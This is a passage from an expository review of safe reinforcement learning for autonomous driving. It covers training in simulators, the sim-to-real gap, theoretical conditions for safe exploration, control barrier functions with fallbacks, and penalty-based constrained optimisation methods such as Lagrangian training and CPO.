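# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving without a high-fidelity simulator

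## Why learned driving policies are trained in simulators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. It produced the board-game program AlphaZero and systems that race drones, and researchers now apply it to self-driving cars. In driving, the program learns a policy, which is a rule that turns what the vehicle observes into a driving action. Nearly all of this work happens in simulators because the policy learns by making mistakes, and on a road some of those mistakes would be crashes. But a realistic simulator is hard to build and never matches the world exactly. This raises the question of whether a driving policy can learn safely without one and, if some other mechanism has to keep the car safe, how the design of that mechanism limits where the car can drive.

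### The learning loop

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) introduces a driving simulator and a standard task that illustrates the reinforcement learning loop. At each step, the policy receives a state that includes 240 distance readings around the car, similar to a laser scanner's, with a range of 50 metres. The state also includes the car's speed, heading and steering, its distance from the road's edges, and the positions of the next checkpoints on the route. The policy then chooses how much to steer and how much to accelerate or brake. The simulator moves the car and the traffic forward one step and returns a new state and a reward. The reward is one point per metre gained along the lane, plus up to a tenth of a point for speed, so a car that advances one metre at 40 km/h (half the permitted maximum) earns 1.05 points. Arriving earns 10 points. Hitting another vehicle or leaving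 the drivable area loses 5 points and ends the drive.

Training repeats this loop many times and adjusts the policy so that actions leading to high totals become more likely. The policy also has to explore, which means trying actions other than the ones that currently look best, to find out whether they are better. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) shows how a policy can learn from crashes during exploration. Its policy, Roach, drives in CARLA, an open-source city simulator, and outputs a probability distribution over steering and acceleration. When a drive ends in a collision or a run red light, an extra term in the training objective pushes the acceleration choices of the last 100 steps (ten seconds of driving) towards slowing down, so the policy has to make the mistake before it gets this correction.

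A penalty of 5 points in the MetaDrive reward cancels out five metres of progress. A crash also loses the policy whatever reward it would have earned later in the drive, but enough progress can still outweigh the total loss. Many researchers therefore keep a separate cost, a number that counts unsafe events such as collisions. In MetaDrive's safety task, the car carries on after a collision, and every step in collision adds 1 to the cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem in which the policy should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost under a limit. Li and colleagues set the limit at 1 per drive. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a policy can meet it and still collide on some drives.

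All of this is online training, in which the policy learns from the consequences of its own actions as it drives. Offline training uses a fixed set of recorded driving, so the policy cannot cause a crash while it learns. Li and colleagues included two offline methods in their comparison, both trained on 36,000 recorded steps of human driving. But good drivers rarely get into the situations that a half-trained policy does, so their recordings contain little about how to recover from them. Zhang and colleagues use this point to argue for letting a policy learn from its own driving.

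### How much driving it takes

Roach trained for ten million steps at ten decisions a second, which amounts to about 278 hours of driving. For comparison, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of city driving from the robotaxi company Waymo, contains over 250 hours, according to *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023).

A fleet of test cars could cover 278 hours within days, but no operator would accept the way the cars would drive during those hours. Roach learned from scratch, without human demonstrations, so its early driving was close to random steering in city traffic. One training run is also usually not enough. Li and colleagues repeated every experiment five times with different random seeds, and a change to the reward generally means training again. Repeated training is practical in simulation, where Roach needed less than a week on a single machine and MetaDrive runs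 at up to 300 frames a second on a standard PC.

### Three jobs that come apart

The simulator supplies driving experience, makes crashes harmless, and tests the finished policy. A method can use it for some of these purposes and not others. The offline methods in *MetaDrive* learned from recordings and had no exploration to make harmless, but Li and colleagues still tested the resulting policies in the simulator. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a policy learns entirely in CARLA and is then meant to drive a real vehicle without any reinforcement learning on the road, so the final test takes place outside the simulator. A car could also learn on a closed track behind a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. It would get its experience from the real world and its protection from the filter, but its developers might still want a simulator for testing.

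A claim that a policy learned to drive "without a simulator" may refer to any of these jobs. The distinction matters because recordings can replace a simulator as a source of experience, but they don't protect a car that explores.

### Kinds of simulator

The best-known simulator in academic work is CARLA, which *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes in detail. CARLA renders photorealistic streets in changing weather and light, simulates cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging), and models tyre friction and suspension. This makes it a high-fidelity simulator, one designed to closely reproduce real sensor data, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users. Simple simulators give the policy positions and shapes and use basic vehicle and traffic models. MetaDrive lies between the two. It is not photorealistic,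 so it runs faster, but it still uses a physics engine to move its cars. It can assemble any number of road layouts from standard blocks or import them from recordings.

Log replay puts the policy's car into a recorded scene and moves the other road users along their recorded paths, whatever the policy does. *DriveMLP* (2026) deliberately trains with log replay. Because the other cars never deviate, the original driver's path remains a valid reference, and the reward can compare the policy's position with it at every step. A reactive simulator needs a model of how the other road users respond. This is often a hand-written rule called the intelligent driver model (IDM), which sets a car's speed from the distance to the vehicle ahead and their relative speed. Learned simulators use neural networks fitted to recorded driving. Some of these networks control the other road users, as in *SimNet*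 (2021), while others, called world models, predict what follows from an action.

### Four ways to mislead a policy

Simulator fidelity covers sensor data, vehicle dynamics, the behaviour of other road users and the mix of scenarios. A simulator can be good at one and poor at another. CARLA's streets look real, for instance, but Delavari and colleagues cite the limited realism of its traffic as one reason Roach transfers poorly.

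Policies in CARLA often receive a bird's-eye map that the simulator draws from its own record of every object's position. *Sim2Real-AD* notes that these maps are spatially complete. A real car has to build its map from sensor data, which leaves gaps wherever something like a parked van blocks the view. A policy trained only on complete maps may mistake a gap for empty road.

Because their dynamics differ, a simulated car and a real one respond differently to the same command. *Sim2Real-AD* lists wheelbase, steering ratio, actuator delay and the contact between tyre and road among the causes. For example, a policy trained on a simulated car with no actuator delay can learn steering corrections that come too late on a real car. *MILER* (2026), which deals with off-road driving, warns that such mismatches can cause instability as speed rises. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real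 Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats accurately modelling all the relevant effects as infeasible. Its method instead uses a conventional controller to steer the real car along the path of a virtual car.

The clearest measurements concern the behaviour of other road users. Fu and colleagues trained one policy among IDM cars, which brake to avoid hitting it, and another among replayed cars, which do not. The first policy collided in 6.50% of test runs with IDM cars and 25.15% with replayed cars. The second collided less often in both tests, at 4.91% and 8.67% respectively. Fu and colleagues believe that the first policy relied on the IDM cars to brake, so it had little to gain from learning to stop. A human driver in the other car may have prevented some of its collisions with replayed cars, but the second policy collided about a third as often in the same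 traffic.

Log replay can also make a planner look more dangerous than it is. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) further trained a learned driving planner on examples of how to avoid road users who emerge from behind an obstacle. The planner became more cautious, but in log replay of 148 recorded encounters it came into contact with another road user in 23.4% of runs, against 3.4% for a control without those examples. Most of the extra contacts were cars running into it from behind as it slowed, because a replayed car cannot brake in response. When the following cars could brake, with a tenth of a second's delay in what they saw, the rates were 4.1% and 3.4%. With a full second's delay, the cautious planner's rate was 6.1%. Replay had therefore exaggerated a fault that was partly real, since some of the planner's stops were too sharp for a driver behind. Reinforcement learning in replayed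 traffic, with a penalty for every contact, could teach a policy not to brake at all.

Log replay can also hide faults. In *SimNet*, a planner did not move at an intersection when the surrounding traffic reacted to it. Log replay could not have exposed this fault, because the neighbouring cars move as they did in the recording, and their movement can prompt the planner to go.

Learned traffic models improve on both counts but do not eliminate either problem. In the tests of *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), replay produced many collisions once the policy's car departed from the recording, and all the learned traffic models produced far fewer. But the models that copied recorded driving most closely did not always react best. A model can fit the recordings well and still react poorly when a nearby car does something absent from them.

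Simulators can also differ from real roads in their mix of scenarios. Li and colleagues trained policies on growing numbers of artificial road layouts and tested them on real scenes from Waymo's recordings. Training on more layouts improved performance on unseen artificial roads but not on the real ones. With the training set fixed at 100 scenes, raising the share of real ones increased success on the real test scenes. But real recordings contain very little danger. Ma and colleagues searched 33,648 recordings for hidden vehicles that emerged into the path of the reference car and found three cases that met their criteria, so a policy could train on all of those recordings and hardly ever encounter the situation.

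### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance or safety when a policy trained in simulation drives in the physical world. All four parts of fidelity contribute to it, but how much each contributes depends on what the policy observes. Zhang and colleagues expect a bird's-eye map to narrow the gap, because it omits most of what differs between a rendered street and a real one. A policy that takes such a map as input does not need photorealistic images, so a training simulator may not have to be realistic in every respect. The policy still needs traffic that behaves plausibly and a car that responds like the real one, and on the road it needs a perception system good enough to produce the map. Narrowing the gap this way does not show that it can be closed. Fu and colleagues started their scenes from real recordings to shrink the gap, and they still describe it as an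 important limitation for any framework based on simulation.

Researchers openly acknowledge their dependence on simulators. Delavari and colleagues reviewed around 100 papers that use CARLA and concluded that the overwhelming majority of such studies "remain confined to simulation", with real-world performance essentially unverified. Many of the papers leave road tests to future work. The review also criticises the simulated tests, which tend to neglect actuation errors and so overestimate the safety margin. Because the review selected papers that use a simulator, it cannot show how common road testing is in driving research as a whole.

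*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), a more recent case, prepares a policy for rare and dangerous situations by training it against simulated traffic that keeps adapting to its current weaknesses. The paper lists "reliance on high-fidelity simulators for online RL training" as a limitation that makes the method hard to scale. All of its experiments ran in MetaDrive, a simulator whose designers gave up photorealism for speed, so the limitation can hardly be about rendering alone. Online training needs a great many interactions, and somebody still has to build even a lightweight simulator, fill it with believable traffic and run it. The paper suggests offline reinforcement learning as an alternative, which would remove the need for a simulator to supply training experience, but the policy would still have to be tested somewhere.

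## Theory: what safe learning needs when there is no simulator

In a simulator, every mistake is reversible because the car can start again after a crash. On a road, something has to prevent the crash, and a body of theory deals with what a learner must know in advance for that to be possible. The answer depends on the definition of "safe", because researchers use the word for several requirements that differ considerably in how many crashes they permit.

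### Average cost, probability and every state

A CMDP limits the expected cost. Let $c_t$ be the cost that the car incurs at step $t$, when it acts in state $s_t$. A policy $\pi$ meets the limit $d$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\dots\big]\le d.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many drives, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. If each collision has a cost of 1, costs are not discounted, and the limit is 0.02 per drive, a policy that collides 200 times in 10,000 drives meets the limit exactly.

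Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 500 adds only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, to the sum. *Safe CoR* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained policies in MetaDrive with a cost of 1 for each unsafe event, such as a collision or road departure, and a threshold of 0.02. Unlike the limit in the example above, this threshold is a rate per step. The discounted sum may therefore reach 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, which corresponds to about 20 unsafe events in an episode of 1,000 steps.

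A limit on the finished policy also does not constrain the driving done to train it. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, apply the limit while collecting training data as well. They acknowledge that their method does not control the cost effectively early in training if its cost estimates are still unreliable. A car learning on the road would most need protection during that period.

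The second kind of constraint limits the probability of a violation. Let $h(s)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the clearance the car should keep, so that $h$ is non-negative in safe states. The requirement is

$$\Pr\big(h(s_t)\ge 0\ \text{for all}\ t\le T\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Its strength depends on $T$. If $T$ covers one drive and $\delta$ is 0.02, about 200 drives in 10,000 may again include a crash. If $T$ covers the whole of training, there is a 98% chance that no crash happens, which is far harder to achieve. Roach, the CARLA policy described earlier, trained for ten million steps. If the risks at each step are added up, keeping the total below 1% over such a run requires an average risk below one in a billion per step.

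Researchers sometimes relax this requirement in their experiments. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, prove a guarantee that covers all of exploration, but their experiments use a looser setting that aims for safety in each iteration separately. They explain that the joint guarantee makes behaviour conservative because every step beyond the known safe region uses up some of the permitted probability of failure.

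The strictest kind of constraint applies at every state:

$$h(s_t)\ge 0\quad\text{for all}\ t\ \text{and all disturbances}\ w_t\in W.$$

Here $W$ is the set of disturbances the designer allows for, which might include gusts of wind, measurement errors and the movements of other cars. The constraint must never be violated while the disturbances stay inside $W$, but there is no guarantee if they leave it.

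Some guarantees are easy to misread because they combine a high probability with a limit on expected cost. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that, with probability $1-\delta$, their method satisfies its safety constraint in every training episode. But that constraint limits expected cost, so crashes can happen even when the guarantee holds. Crashes can also happen under "zero violation". *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) defines violation as the amount by which each policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, summed over all training episodes. A policy that averages 0.02 collisions per drive under a limit of 0.02 therefore has zero violation.

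### Why a learner needs prior knowledge

Suppose a car must pass an obstacle on the left or the right. One side is clear, the other ends in a fatal drop, and nothing the car can observe tells them apart. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner tries the left side first, which must be the same whichever side has the drop. The car then crashes fatally with probability $p$ if the drop is on the left and $1-p$ if it is on the right, and the larger of these numbers is at least one half. A better algorithm or more training time cannot lower this bound, because the learner can only find out which side is clear by trying one, and the first try may be fatal.

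Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) makes the same point about CMDPs: without further assumptions, a learner cannot know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

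Most learning theory assumes that every error is recoverable, either because something resets the learner periodically or because the learner can get from any state to any other. A simulator that can be reset satisfies this assumption, but a real road doesn't. Plaut and colleagues point out that a vehicle can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Without the assumption, a learner needs prior knowledge or outside help to learn safely.

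Some methods need neither and learn from failures instead. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes one that requires no knowledge of the problem beyond a signal that a catastrophic failure has occurred. That signal is easy to obtain in a simulator, but learning from it on a road would require real failures.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, find that giving the learner a safe way to do nothing only partly solves the problem of safe learning. In each round, their learner sees a situation and then either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing is positive in the most familiar situation and changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

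Now suppose that there are 100 rounds, and that every situation lies 100 units from the familiar one. If the reward can fall by 1 per unit, committing might earn 1 in all of these situations or lose 99 in all of them, and the learner can't tell which. Averaged over these two possibilities, a learner that ever commits falls short of the best possible total by at least 49.5, and one that never commits falls short by 50. Abstaining also reveals nothing about what committing would have earned, just as a parked car avoids driving mistakes but learns nothing about driving. To learn, the learner needs some situations close enough to what it knows that trying something is an acceptable risk.

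Outside help can replace this prior knowledge. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the learner starts with no knowledge of its environment but can ask a mentor, who shows what to do in the current state. The learner asks when a state is unlike those it has seen, and it transfers what it learned to similar states. They prove that the learner's average shortfall against the mentor goes to zero, and so does its rate of asking. A human safety driver could be the mentor. But the proven rate is slow. For a state described by $n$ numbers, the bound on the total shortfall grows with the number of steps $T$ as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the average shortfall that the bound permits takes $2^{2n+2}$ times as many steps, which is about four million times as many for a state of ten numbers. Real learners may do much better than this worst-case bound, but it doesn't guarantee that supervision can end soon.

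### What the theorems assume instead

Theorems about safe exploration without a mentor usually start from something the learner already knows to be safe, and add an assumption that lets it judge whether nearby options are also safe.

Turchetta and colleagues start from a set of safe states and assume that the safety margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, where the learner knows $L$. For example, if the margin at a visited position is at least 0.5 m and $L$ is 0.1 m per metre, every position within 5 m is safe. The learner can move to the edge of this region, measure the margin there and repeat the reasoning. They say the task is impossible without some regularity assumption of this kind. A patch of black ice would violate the assumption, because grip changes abruptly at its edge.

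Their method also requires a safe way to reach each new state and a safe way back. They tested it on maps of the surface of Mars, where a simulated rover that could climb slopes of up to 30° had to explore the ground around a crater. A version without the return condition quickly reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only whether it could return, using a model that treated Mars as flat, crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. With both conditions, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. The method assumes that the learner knows exactly where each action leads, which is hard to meet for a car on a wet road.

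*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) presents a method for learning safely when the dynamics are partly unknown. The learner has a rough physical model, an initial policy that is safe near one operating point, and a statistical model whose error stays within a stated band with high probability. It also uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If every step lowers this measure, even under the least favourable dynamics within the band, the system returns to its goal. The learner collects data only inside the region where this holds. These data narrow the error band, which can allow the region to grow.

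Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that the state a car returns to could be driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane, but their experiment used a simulated pendulum. The initial policy was good enough to start from even though it came from a model with too low a mass and no friction. The method is hard to scale up because it checks the condition on a grid of states. With 100 values for each quantity, a pendulum's angle and speed give 10,000 grid points, while a car model with six quantities gives a trillion.

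Work on CMDPs replaces the safe region with a safe policy. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show that a learner that knows a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin, can achieve zero violation with arbitrarily high probability. If such a policy exists but the learner doesn't know it, the total violation is bounded but need not be zero. Liaw and Plaut explain that this margin, together with a bound on how bad any one step can be, lets the learner explore aggressively with some known probability.

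Suppose that the known policy averages 0.01 collisions per drive, the limit is 0.02, and an exploratory drive causes at most one collision. The learner can then explore in about 1% of its drives. Over 10,000 drives, 101 exploratory drives cause at most 101 collisions and the known policy causes about 99 more, which brings the total to the limit of 200. The assumption also rules out a limit of zero, because no policy can average fewer than zero collisions. These theorems therefore do not cover the requirement that a car never crash while it learns.

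Wendl and colleagues also start from a safe policy, which they call a prior, but theirs may come from recorded data or from an imperfect simulator. Let $\mu_0$ be the simulator's prediction of the next state and $u$ a bound on the sim-to-real gap. The prior must meet the cost limit under every dynamics model that differs from $\mu_0$ by no more than $u$. A crude simulator can therefore be enough if the bound on its error is correct. But a cruder simulator has a larger $u$, so the prior must be more cautious to be safe under all the models within that bound. If $u$ is large enough, there may be no safe policy to start from.

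During training, their method adds the cost so far in the drive to a pessimistic forecast of the future cost if the learner takes its proposed action and the prior drives from then on. If the total is below the limit, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, the prior takes over. The forecast includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the prior takes over sooner in unfamiliar states. The learner can still try risky behaviour, but only inside a world model it has learned from the data.

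Most of these methods assume separate episodes with a reset in between. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), the learner operates in one continuous run without resets. Its plans must satisfy all constraints and end in a known safe set under every dynamics model that is still plausible. The constraints hold at every step of the run with probability $1-\delta$. This guarantee depends on bounded noise, smooth dynamics with a known limit on their complexity, and known constraints.

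Their analysis also shows that, because the learner expands its set of safe policies gradually, it cannot count on finding a safe policy that is cut off from those it knows. For example, a car that knows how to pass an obstacle on the left might never learn to pass it on the right, because the paths in between lead into the obstacle. Slowing to a stop, if that is also safe, may connect the two manoeuvres.

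### The barrier condition and its error bound

The theorems so far concern learning as a whole. A safety filter needs a test that it can apply to a single action, and a control barrier function (CBF) provides one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, use such a test in SOAR-Flow, a method that continues to train a driving policy while a filter corrects its actions. The CBF is a margin $h$ like the one defined above, and the filter accepts an action only if the model predicts that

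$$h_{t+1}\ge\rho\,h_t,\qquad 0\le\rho<1.$$

The decay factor $\rho$ limits how fast the car may use up its margin. With $\rho=0.9$, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth per step. At ten steps a second, a car with 10 m to spare may close in at up to 10 m/s, and one with 1 m to spare at up to 1 m/s. If the model is exact, applying the condition repeatedly gives $h_t\ge\rho^t h_0$, so a margin that starts non-negative stays non-negative.

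Real cars deviate from the model. Suppose that the actual margin after each step can be smaller than the condition requires by up to $\bar\epsilon$. Then

$$h_1\ge\rho h_0-\bar\epsilon,$$

$$h_2\ge\rho h_1-\bar\epsilon\ge\rho^2h_0-(1+\rho)\bar\epsilon,$$

and after $t$ steps the errors form a geometric series:

$$h_t\ge\rho^t h_0-\frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}\,\bar\epsilon.$$

This is the safety part of Theorem 1 in the SOAR-Flow paper. Each step multiplies earlier errors by $\rho$, so their total stays bounded, and the guaranteed margin approaches $-\bar\epsilon/(1-\rho)$ as $t$ grows. With $\rho = 0.9$ and an error of 0.02 m per step, this limit is −0.02/0.1 = −0.2 m. A car that starts with a 1 m margin has almost no guaranteed margin left after 17 steps, or 1.7 seconds, and from then on the guarantee no longer rules out the car intruding on its required clearance.

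Adding 0.2 m to the required clearance from the start solves this. The filter then works with $h-0.2$, which may fall to −0.2 m in the worst case, leaving the true margin $h$ at zero.

The choice of $\rho$ therefore affects where the car can go. With the same error, a decay factor of 0.99 requires 2 m of extra clearance, while 0.5 requires only 4 cm. A car that needs an extra 2 m on each side can't pass through many city streets. But a factor of 0.5 allows the car to use up half its margin in a single step, so it may approach an obstacle fast and have to brake late and hard.

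The bound holds only at the moments when the filter checks. At 10 m/s and ten checks a second, the car travels a metre between checks, and the designer has to cover that interval separately. The theorem also assumes that $\bar\epsilon$ is known and that the filter can always find an acceptable action.

### Fallbacks and continued feasibility

This last assumption, which control engineers call feasibility, can fail even when every check so far has succeeded. For example, suppose a car approaches a stopped lorry at a steady 15 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 6 m/s each second. Here $h$ is the distance to the lorry, $\rho=0.9$, and there are ten steps a second. At 15 m, the condition allows the car to advance 1.5 m in the next step, exactly the distance it covers at its current speed, so the filter accepts. At 13.5 m, the condition allows only 1.35 m, but the car advances 1.47 m even under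 full braking, so no action passes the check. The car needs 18.75 m to stop, so it could no longer stop in time when the filter accepted the previous step.

A better margin includes the braking distance. For speed $v$, maximum deceleration $b$ and distance $g$ to the lorry, let $h=g-v^2/(2b)$. Under full braking, $g$ and the braking distance $v^2/(2b)$ shrink by the same amount, so $h$ stays constant and the condition holds. Braking is therefore always an acceptable action as long as $h$ is non-negative. The argument depends on $b$, though. On a wet road where the car can decelerate at only 3 m/s², it needs 37.5 m to stop from 15 m/s.

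Braking is one fallback manoeuvre, a sequence of actions known to keep the car safe or bring it to safety. In more complicated situations, a filter can plan several steps ahead and require each plan to end in a terminal set, a set of safe states where a backup controller can keep the car indefinitely. Before accepting the learner's next action, the filter checks that a safe plan exists from the resulting state to the terminal set. If it finds no such plan at the next step, the car carries out the rest of the old plan and then hands over to the backup controller. The car therefore has a safe action at every step, provided that it had one at the start and behaves as the model predicts.

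If the model is inexact, the plan has to work for every plausible model. Prajapat and colleagues require this, and they note that the car must be able to return to the safe set but does not have to do so after each experiment. SOAR-Flow's filter also requires its plans to end in a terminal set, but the backup controller is only assumed to work under the nominal model, the one without errors. Li, Wang and colleagues assume continued feasibility in their theorem and do not prove it. In their vehicle tests, a controller that used the same checks without a learned policy hit the second of two obstacles on a bend.

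Other methods build their fallback differently. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the current policy, which is safe within the region they have verified, and Wendl and colleagues use their prior. Wendl and colleagues also criticise an earlier method for relying on an emergency stop that can in effect "stop time" at any state. No car can do this, because brakes take time and distance to work, so a learner must start braking while there is still room to stop.

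### What takes over from the simulator

Without a simulator, crashes during learning are real, so safety has to come from a model with an error bound, a fallback that works throughout the area of operation, and assumptions about other road users. The model can be much simpler than a high-fidelity simulator because it doesn't have to produce realistic images, and its predictions can be inaccurate as long as the true outcome lies within the error bound.

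A trustworthy bound on the dynamics is hard to find in practice. Wendl et al. and Prajapat et al. assume that the learner knows a bound on the complexity of the dynamics before it starts. Data can help to estimate this bound or recalibrate a model, but measurements from dry roads don't show how the car will behave on ice. If the bound is too small, the guarantee no longer applies, and the theory provides no way for the car to detect this.

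Other road users fit these assumptions less well than the car's own mechanics do. Wendl and colleagues model disturbances as random noise that is independent at each step, but drivers respond to each other and to the learner. In the barrier bound, an unexpected movement by another road user counts towards the error $\bar\epsilon$. If a cyclist can move towards the car 5 m/s faster than the model predicts, the error is 0.5 m per step at ten steps a second, and with a decay factor of 0.9 the car needs an extra 5 m of clearance.

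The fallback also depends on other drivers. Standing still can serve as a terminal set, since a stationary car stays where it is, but only if the driver behind stops too. If the designer allowed for every physically possible movement, the learner could not use ordinary roads, because an oncoming car two metres to the side can swerve into its lane too quickly for braking to help. On a two-way road without a barrier, the learner can drive only if its designer assumes that oncoming drivers will keep to their side.

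## Simulator experiments: constraints that penalise unsafe behaviour

Most researchers who train a driving policy under a safety limit build the limit into the training objective, so that unsafe driving lowers the score. They use neither a known safe region nor a backup controller. Such a penalty constraint never blocks an action, so the car may collide, and each update changes its driving only a little. The approach needs no model of the car or the traffic, but the policy learns which actions are dangerous mostly by taking them.

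### Putting a price on cost

For a CMDP, let $J_R$ be a policy's expected reward, $J_C$ its expected cost and $d$ the cost limit. Lagrangian training turns this limit into a price. It introduces a number $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and scores a policy $\pi$ by

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training then alternates between two updates. The first holds $\lambda$ fixed and changes the policy to raise $L$, so the policy collects reward but pays $\lambda$ points for each unit of cost. The second adjusts the price:

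$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. If the cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises, and if the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls until it reaches zero.

Suppose the limit is 1 per drive, the policy averages 5, and $\eta$ is 0.05. The multiplier starts at zero and rises by 0.2 at each update. In MetaDrive, where a metre of progress earns about one point, a unit of cost cancels the reward for about 20 cm of progress after the first update and about 10 m after 50 updates at the same cost. Collisions that used to increase the policy's net reward no longer do, so the policy begins to avoid them.

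The multiplier reacts late, though. If the cost drops to 2, the multiplier keeps rising, because 2 is still over the limit. If the cost then drops to zero, the multiplier falls by 0.05 per update, so it needs 200 updates to get from 10 back to zero. During that time the policy may be far more cautious than the limit requires, and once the multiplier is low again, the collisions can return.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observed such swings in the training curves for *SafeRL-Kit*, their toolkit for comparing these methods on driving tasks. Their Lagrangian methods were also sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size. A larger step size could degrade performance dramatically, so they set the multiplier's step size to a thirtieth of the policy's.

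Their own method, exact penalty optimisation, avoids the problem by keeping the penalty factor $\kappa$ constant. It adds a penalty of $\kappa$ for each unit of predicted cost above the limit and no penalty below it. The constrained and penalised problems have the same solutions if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the best multiplier. Nobody knows that multiplier in advance, but Zhang and colleagues found that the training curves hardly changed once $\kappa$ was large enough, and they recommend values above 5.

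### Constrained policy optimisation

An older approach tries to keep every update within the limit instead of waiting for a penalty to take effect. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) presented what they describe as the first general-purpose algorithm of this kind with guarantees of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". They tested it on simulated walking robots.

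Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) chooses each change $\Delta$ in the policy's parameters by solving a small problem:

$$\max_\Delta\ g^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+q^\top\Delta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta\le k.$$

Here $g$ and $q$ are the directions in which reward and cost rise fastest, and $c$ is the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit. The matrix $H$ measures how much a change in the parameters changes the policy's behaviour, and $k$ caps that change because $g$ and $q$ are accurate only near the current policy. If no permitted step can bring the cost under the limit, the algorithm takes a step that lowers the cost, regardless of the effect on reward.

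The word "near" is needed because CPO estimates all these quantities from a sample of driving and approximates curved functions with straight lines. The matrix calculation takes a lot of computation for a large network. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) describes a simpler successor that avoids this calculation and performed better on simulated control tasks while approximately satisfying the constraints.

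Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, adapted CPO to driving. A single car can get into a dangerous state from which no small policy change will meet the limit, even if the policy is good elsewhere. Wen and colleagues therefore had several simulated cars drive at once under the same policy, and updated it using only the samples for which a small change could meet the limit.

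In the first experiment, four cars learned to steer along a lane 3 m wide at a constant 50 km/h. All four stayed in the lane throughout training in five runs. Cars trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method without a safety constraint, left the lane several times. This is a good result, but the task had no other traffic and the cars did not control their speed.

The second experiment shows how much safety depends on the chosen limit. One central policy controlled the acceleration of three cars crossing an intersection on fixed paths. A collision added 50 to the risk score, and the limit was 5. Ignoring discounting, a policy could average one collision in ten crossings and still meet this limit. Wen and colleagues report that their method kept the risk around the limit, while PPO's risk was about 30. They consider a value close to the limit better than one far below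 it, because caution slows the cars down. They classify their algorithm as "approximately safe", which is more accurate than their conclusion that it can guarantee the safety constraints during learning.

### How far penalties reduce collisions

Penalties work well when the policy gets frequent feedback about unsafe behaviour. In one of the SafeRL-Kit tasks, a small simulated car earns reward for progress along a road, and each step above 1.5 m/s counts as a violation. Without a constraint, the car broke the speed limit on nearly all 500 steps. The Lagrangian method reduced this to about 7 steps and the exact penalty to about 5.

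Collisions are rarer than speeding, so they give the policy less to learn from. In MetaDrive, with twice the usual traffic density, Zhang and colleagues got their lowest cost from feasible actor-critic, which uses a network to set a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. After a million training steps, it still averaged 3.29 unsafe steps per drive. If these were spread evenly over a full drive of 1,000 steps, the discounted cost would be about 0.33, roughly three times the method's limit of 0.1.

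*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that CMDP methods often fail to reach zero violations because a policy has fewer accidents to learn from as it improves, which makes the last ones the hardest to remove.

SafeRL-Kit also includes two methods, Safety Layer and Recovery RL, that correct or replace individual actions. Both had higher costs in MetaDrive than the constrained objectives, at 12.91 and 14.18 per drive. But both learned their estimates of danger during the same training, and Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the methods' weakness to errors in those estimates. The comparison therefore does not cover filters that start with a sound model of the vehicle. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) extends the toolkit to six tasks, including driving.

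### A second constraint on the next five states

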